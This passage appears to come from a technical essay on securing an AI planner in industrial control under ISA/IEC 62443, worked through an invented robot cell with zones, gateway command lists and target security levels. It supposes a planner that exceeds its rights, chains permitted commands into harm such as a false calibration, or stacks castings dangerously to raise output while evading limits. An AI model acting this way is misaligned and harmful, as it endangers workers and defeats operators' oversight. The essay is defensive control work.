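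The attributes don't all improve together. The security laboratory Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 226 challenges, and Socket reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found almost no difference in evasion, 52% against 51%, and no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An owner who upgraded from Sol to Astra would get a planner that is much better at finding weaknesses but only about as good at hiding.

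Suppose the planner at the waterworks starts with a weak model that has simple means and generic skills. SL 2 would be enough to protect against its deliberate attempts to exceed its rights. A year later the supplier installs a model with sophisticated means and IACS-specific skills, and SL 3 is now needed. If the supplier then moves the planner to a large computing cluster, its resources may take it to SL 4. Its account name, permissions and place in the dosing zone stay the same throughout, so the owner could not learn from the access records that the planner had moved up two levels.

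A stronger model can also do more with the same permissions. If the planner may send 20 different commands, there are 20^5 = 3.2 million possible sequences of five. Most are useless, some are harmful, and nobody at the waterworks has checked them all. A weak model will rarely find a harmful sequence that serves its objective, such as the false calibration followed by a night of cheap pumping, but a stronger one is more likely to. Each command in the sequence would pass the permission check.

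The security levels also don't capture growth in skill beyond SL 3. The highest values for means and skills are "sophisticated" and "IACS-specific", and both already appear at SL 3, so a model ten times better than today's would still have the same two values.

After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, saying in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC is concerned with attackers outside the organisation. A waterworks that installs one of those models as its planner has another reason to reassess its risks each time the supplier replaces the model.

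## Where to place the planner and what target levels to set

Deciding which zone to put the planner in is more useful to the owner than asking which level it deserves, because the zone determines whether anything checks the planner's commands before they reach the machine. The question of level is less helpful because a planner's account and permissions can stay the same while the model behind them improves. A robot cell, the fenced area around an industrial robot, is a good example to work through because it has few parts and its hazards are easy to picture.

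### The robot cell

In this invented cell, a robot arm picks metal castings out of a bin and stacks them on pallets. A few times per shift, a worker opens the gate and wheels a full pallet away. The cell has four parts:

- *Planner.* It runs on an industrial computer beside the fence, receives camera images and work orders, and decides which casting to pick and where to put it. The supplier built it on a general AI model and releases a new version every three months.
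- *Motion controller.* It turns each command into movements of the arm's joints, using a fixed program. The planner has valid credentials for it.
- *Safety controller.* It cuts power to the arm's motors when somebody opens the gate or presses the emergency stop. It has its own hardware, and the planner has no account on it.
- *Link to the company network.* It ends at a small server that receives work orders and update files and sends out production records.

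The arm can move at 2 metres per second, and its moving mass with the casting is 30 kg. The worst outcome is the worker's death. Stopping the cell costs money but endangers nobody, so the cell is easier to protect than the waterworks, where shutting off the chlorine is dangerous.

### How part 3-2 divides the cell

Part 3-2 has a general rule for grouping assets (ZCR 3.1) and five rules for separating particular kinds of equipment. ISA's free preview gives only their headings, so the details here come from paraphrases.

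| Rule | What it separates | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| ZCR 3.2 | Business equipment | The company network stays outside the cell's zones |
| ZCR 3.3 | Safety-related assets | The safety controller gets its own zone |
| ZCR 3.4 | Temporarily connected devices | A technician's laptop |
| ZCR 3.5 | Wireless devices | None, because the cameras use cables |
| ZCR 3.6 | Devices connected over external networks | The planner, if it runs on the supplier's servers |

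No rule covers software that decides what a machine does, so a planner inside the cell falls under ZCR 3.1, where the criteria conflict. The planner and the motion controller are next to each other and do one job together, which favours a single zone. But they need different access, since the planner only has to move the arm while a technician has to reprogram the controller. Different organisations also maintain them, which is another reason to separate them. An assessor could defend either choice as compliant with the standard.

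The rule on safety-related assets is stricter. If the owner can't separate them from other assets, the whole zone counts as safety-related. Suppose the supplier offers a feature that slows the arm when the planner's camera shows a person nearby. If the assessors rely on that feature to protect the worker, the planner becomes safety-related, and so does everything else in its zone.

The owner should not rely on the feature. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, is the main government guidance on AI in industrial control. It concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data. The cell can still use the feature as long as the risk assessment gives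 no credit for it and the safety controller works without it.

A planner could also reach the safety controller through the motion controller. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification on how the 62443 series applies to machine safety controls, covers weaknesses that an attacker can reach through other parts of the machine. The connection between the two controllers should therefore carry only stop signals and status messages, sent by the safety controller. Engineers can change the safety program at the safety controller itself.

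### Illustrative target levels

The SL-T vectors below are illustrative values for this invented cell, and no source prescribes them. A planner matches none of the attacker profiles, so the vectors follow Braband's method of starting at level 1 and raising individual entries scenario by scenario. The entries in each vector are, in order, identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability.

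The planner gets (3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3):

- Level 3 for identification gives it an identity of its own. CISA likewise wants the AI's identity in the logs to be distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts.
- Level 2 for use control makes the motion controller check the planner's permissions. Level 3 would restrict its movements hardly any further, and nobody could give the dual approval of level 4 every few seconds.
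- Level 3 for integrity adds automatic alerts when files change and cryptographic protection for commands in transit.
- Level 2 for data flow blocks all traffic across the zone boundary that the owner hasn't approved, and level 2 for response to events adds continuous monitoring.
- Level 3 for availability keeps the planner from flooding other systems with traffic.

The motion controller gets (2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2). The 3 is for data flow, because levels 3 and above require a zone to be able to cut itself off from all outside communication. The safety controller gets (3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2), with one added requirement of dual approval for changes to its program. The link gets (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1), with a 2 for confidentiality because production records leave the cell through it.

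| Zone | Planner and motion controller together | Planner in its own zone | Planner as an outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | (3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3), shared | (3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1) |
| Motion controller | (3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3), shared | (2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2) |
| Safety controller | (3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2) | (3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2) | (3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2) |
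| Company link | (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2) |

If the planner and the motion controller share a zone, that zone has one vector, which takes the higher of their two values in each position. The motion controller must then meet level 3 for identification, integrity and availability only because it shares a zone with the planner. Components certified above level 2 seem to be rare, so the owner would probably need compensating countermeasures for the motion controller. Each conduit also takes the higher value of the two zones it connects. The safety controller's vector never changes, since its protection shouldn't depend on where the planner is placed.

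### Planner and motion controller in one zone

This is probably the layout an integrator would choose by default. The zone boundary protects the cell against people on the company network, such as an intruder who has taken over an office computer, but not against the planner's commands. ISA defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connects two or more zones, and a channel as a link between assets. The connection from planner to motion controller stays inside one zone, so it is only a channel, and the requirements on zone boundaries don't apply to it.

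The requirements that apply cover logins, permissions and range checks inside the zone, and these allow any speed up to 2 metres per second and any point the arm can reach.

The owner loses no function, because the planner can still correct the arm's path many times a second, for example to follow a casting that slides as the gripper closes on it.

But the owner is also left with all of the planner's risk. If the motion controller accepts program uploads or settings over the same network, the planner, or anyone who takes over its computer, may be able to reach those services too. Apart from the fence, the safety controller is then the only independent safeguard, and it covers less than it seems to. Suppose the supplier trained the planner to raise output, and the planner starts stacking castings higher to save time on pallet changes. A tall stack could stay up until the worker opens the gate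 and then fall on her, even though the safety controller stopped the arm as it should.

### A separate zone and a short list of commands

With the planner in its own zone, its connection to the motion controller becomes a conduit of the filtering kind that Braband describes. Here the filter is a gateway that passes a short list of commands and drops everything else:

| Command | Limit at the gateway |
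|---|---|
| Move to a point | Inside the marked work area, at most 0.5 metres per second, at most one command per second |
| Open or close the gripper | Only above the bin or the pallet, below a set height |
| Place a casting on the pallet | At most four layers |
| Pause | Always permitted |
| Read status | No limit |

The planner can't upload programs or change settings, because neither is on the list. The gateway's own program is short and fixed, so an engineer can check all of it. Whoever administers the planner should have no account on the gateway, so nobody can change both the planner and its limits.

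The boundary now protects the motion controller against the planner itself. It works the same way whether a bad command comes from a faulty camera, a misleading work order, an unintended goal or an intruder on the planner's computer.

The speed limit has a large effect because the energy of a moving mass grows with the square of its speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

At 2 metres per second, the arm and casting carry ½ × 30 × 4 = 60 joules. At 0.5 metres per second they carry 3.75 joules, a sixteenth as much. The lower speed mostly protects the pallet and the equipment as long as the fence and gate switch work, but it also protects the worker if the switch fails.

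The speed limit reduces output. If the arm travels 3 metres for each casting and spends another 10 seconds gripping, releasing and waiting for images, a cycle takes 11.5 seconds at full speed and 16 seconds at the lower speed, ignoring acceleration. The cell therefore handles 225 castings an hour instead of 313, a loss of 28%. The owner could recover most of that by permitting full speed while the safety controller reports a closed gate, but the arm could then hit the pallet at full force again. The planner also can't follow a sliding casting at one command per second, and every new task needs a change to the list.

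The requirements on zone boundaries now apply to the planner's commands. From SL 2, the boundary has to refuse traffic by default and allow only specified exceptions. From SL 3, it also has to be able to isolate the zone completely and to block all traffic if the boundary device fails. But these requirements concern traffic in general, so a firewall that admits the robot's communication protocol could meet all of them and still pass a command to move at full speed.

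The speed limit therefore has to come from the owner, who can record it in the cybersecurity requirements specification under Part 3-2 (ZCR 6). This specification sets out what the design must achieve, and ISAGCA describes it as the basis for the detailed design and later changes. If the owner writes the command list into it, the integrator has to build the gateway to match, and nobody can properly loosen a limit later without a recorded change.

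CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator can't approve every pick, but the gateway could also stop passing commands after three rejections in a minute and wait for the operator to check the cell.

The main remaining risk is a harmful sequence of commands that are all on the list. The four-layer limit prevents the tall stack because someone anticipated that hazard, but a planner could still build four badly balanced layers, and the gateway would pass every placement. The gateway is also a trusted component, so a mistake in its program affects the cell just as a mistake in any other trusted component would.

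### The planner as an outside service

The supplier may prefer to run the planner on its own servers, with the cell sending images and receiving commands. The planner would still be part of the owner's assessment, because ISAGCA says that cloud systems which perform control functions belong to the system under consideration. It would go in a separate zone under ZCR 3.6, and the owner would have to set a target level for equipment that another company runs.

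The boundary now has to protect the cell against the supplier's staff, anyone who breaks into the supplier, and anything that happens on the network in between. The requirements for access over untrusted networks apply, and from SL 2 someone in an assigned role has to explicitly approve each access request. Approval would become a formality for a service that connects all day, but the owner can make it useful by having the shift supervisor open the connection at the start of the shift and close it at the end. From SL 2, information on untrusted networks also has to be encrypted. The supplier's logs matter more as well, so the planner's vector has a 3 for response to events, the level at which the owner's tools can retrieve logs automatically.

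The owner loses precise control of timing. If a command takes a tenth of a second to arrive, an arm at full speed moves 20 centimetres in that time, so the service can plan the next hour's work but shouldn't steer the arm. The cell also loses its planner whenever the connection fails.

CISA prefers a stricter arrangement, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access into the control network. In the robot cell, the link server would send out the images and work orders, and the service would return a plan for the next hour. The operator would watch the plan run in a simulation before loading it into the cell. The planner would then have only an advisory role, with the operator approving one plan an hour instead of hundreds of movements. The gateway in front of the motion controller would still check each movement.

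That leaves an operator who may approve plans without checking them, and a supplier who may replace the model without telling anyone. CISA suggests dealing with suppliers through contracts. The terms it suggests include notice when the supplier finds that the AI can take inappropriate actions, the option to run the AI on the owner's premises or without a constant internet connection, and a way for the operator to turn AI features off.

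For this cell, the separate zone is the best of the three layouts. The outside service is reasonable for planning ahead if a person loads the plan. A shared zone would be defensible only if the planner could do little harm at full speed, as with a small arm that moves empty boxes.

### Keeping essential functions running

The gateway can also block something the plant needs. Part 3-3 covers this in clause 4.2, "Support of essential functions", one of the constraints that IEC places ahead of the seven foundational requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks Part 3 Network and System Security Sec 3*, a synopsis of India's edition of part 3-3, states that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures, but may temporarily interrupt functions that aren't essential. The synopsis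 describes identifying the essential functions as a key step in risk assessment, and mentions engineering support as one that may not be essential.

In the robot cell, the emergency stop, the gate switch and the operator's ability to stop the arm by hand are essential, and none of their signals should pass through the gateway. The emergency stop connects directly to the safety controller, so it works even if the gateway fails and blocks all other traffic.

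The owner decides whether planning is essential. If it isn't, the gateway may block the planner at any time, and the cell may isolate itself whenever something looks wrong. If production comes to depend on the planner and the owner declares planning essential, these measures conflict with clause 4.2, and the owner would have a legitimate reason to leave the planner connected even when it behaves suspiciously.

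As at the waterworks, the owner needs a way to run without the planner. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-controlled process to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the switch. The cell could keep a fixed program that picks castings from a tray where a worker has laid them out in rows. This would be slower and take more labor, but with it the owner could accurately call the planner non-essential. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI lose their manual skills, so the operators might run the fixed program for one shift a month.

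CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-2 would change the corresponding clause for components, so an owner in Europe who buys a gateway after the amendment is adopted should check the new text.

### Whether zones leave little risk from embedded AI

Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, as saying that anyone who follows the ISA/IEC 62443 series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits permit only the communication the owner has explicitly approved, so the boundary will block the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the owner allows it.

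This is a sound answer to the article's main concern, which is where a manufacturer's data goes and who can see it. The article cites an IBM survey in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. If the planner in the robot cell tried to send camera images to an unknown server, a boundary that refuses traffic by default would stop it. Some data could still leave by an approved path, such as in the production records, unless the link server checks their contents.

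Reynolds's argument doesn't cover harmful commands in the shared zone, where a command to build a dangerously tall stack never crosses a boundary and so can't be blocked at one. An owner who follows part 3-2 can still put the AI in the shared zone, since ZCR 3.1 permits that grouping. In the separate zone, the argument is much stronger because commands do cross a boundary, but it covers only those the owner left off the list. With an outside service, the owner has deliberately approved traffic between the AI and the cell, so the argument doesn't apply to that traffic.

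CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. If the planner is embedded in the motion controller's own software, no conduit can separate them, so the ability to switch off built-in AI is worth asking for before buying the device. The owner can still limit the arm with the safety controller and with physical measures, such as mechanical stops that keep it away from the gate.

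Other practitioners in the same article cover part of what Reynolds leaves out. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure access products, recommends denying AI tools direct access to production equipment and having a person approve the changes they propose for critical infrastructure. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation says that unexpected changes to process variables can indicate a compromised system even when they come from authenticated accounts. Reynolds was making a short remark to a trade magazine and may have been thinking of AI that only analyses data, but his conclusion is too optimistic for a planner that moves a robot arm.

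### When to reopen the target level

An SL-T vector is a judgement made on one date. Part 3-2 requires the owner to document the basis for it in the requirements specification, under separate headings for the threat environment, the assumptions about the operating environment and the tolerable risk. Management then has to approve the result. None of the requirements in ISA's contents list is about repeating the assessment.

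ISAGCA says the owner should revalidate the assessment at a defined interval, in addition to updating it through management of change, but doesn't say how long the interval should be. A revalidation covers incidents since the last review, changes, current vulnerabilities and audit results. The team should include at least one senior person who doesn't operate or maintain the system. IEC describes part 2-1 as guidance on how to develop and evolve the security program, so regular review belongs there as well.

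A revalidation interval that suits ordinary equipment can be far too long for a planner. If the owner revalidates every five years and the supplier releases a model every three months, the supplier will release 20 versions between reviews. The specification might state that the planner has no information about the motion controller's protocol, which could be true of the version tested during design but not of the next one.

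Some changes should therefore reopen the assessment immediately:

| Change | Why it matters | What to check in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Same account, different behaviour | Test the new version in a simulator behind a copy of the gateway |
| New tools, such as writing robot programs or searching the web | New routes for harm, perhaps across a zone boundary | The zone division and the command list |
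| Wider permissions, such as a higher speed or a second arm | Worse consequences | The impact score and the SL-T |
| New inputs, such as emailed work orders | More people can influence the planner's commands | The list of threat sources |
| Change in the process, such as heavier castings | The planner's training no longer matches the job | The speed and stacking limits |
| Move to the supplier's servers | A different actor on the other side of the boundary | Every zone the commands pass through |
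| Loss of the fallback program | Planning becomes essential | Whether the owner can still cut the planner off |

The heavier castings are easy to miss because nobody has changed the planner. CISA says that changes to the production process can cause model drift, where a model becomes less accurate on data its training didn't cover. If the castings weigh 10 kg more, the moving mass rises from 30 to 40 kg, and the kinetic energy at any given speed rises by a third.

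CISA advises owners to update models regularly and refine them continuously with new operating data, but also to validate them in simulated environments before deployment. These are hard to do together. If a planner retrained itself every night, its owner would need to reopen the risk assessment every day, which no owner can do. Grouping the changes into a few releases a year gives up some accuracy but leaves time to test each release.

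Separating the planner also makes reassessment less work. In the shared zone, a new model could do anything the motion controller accepts, so the assessors have to reconsider every scenario. The gateway holds the new model's commands to the same limits as the old one's, so the assessors can concentrate on harmful sequences of permitted commands. They can replay a month of recorded images through both versions and count the commands that the gateway rejects. A jump from 2 rejections in 10,000 commands to 40 is a good reason to delay the upgrade. A low count is weaker evidence for going ahead, because a more capable model may learn to stay within the limits and still stack the castings badly.

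Reopening the assessment will often leave the seven target levels unchanged. The planner's vector already has a 3 wherever level 3 requirements would restrain it, and a better model doesn't make the level 4 requirements any more useful. Usually the command list has to change instead, so a review that only confirms the vector could approve the upgrade and leave the cell less safe than before.
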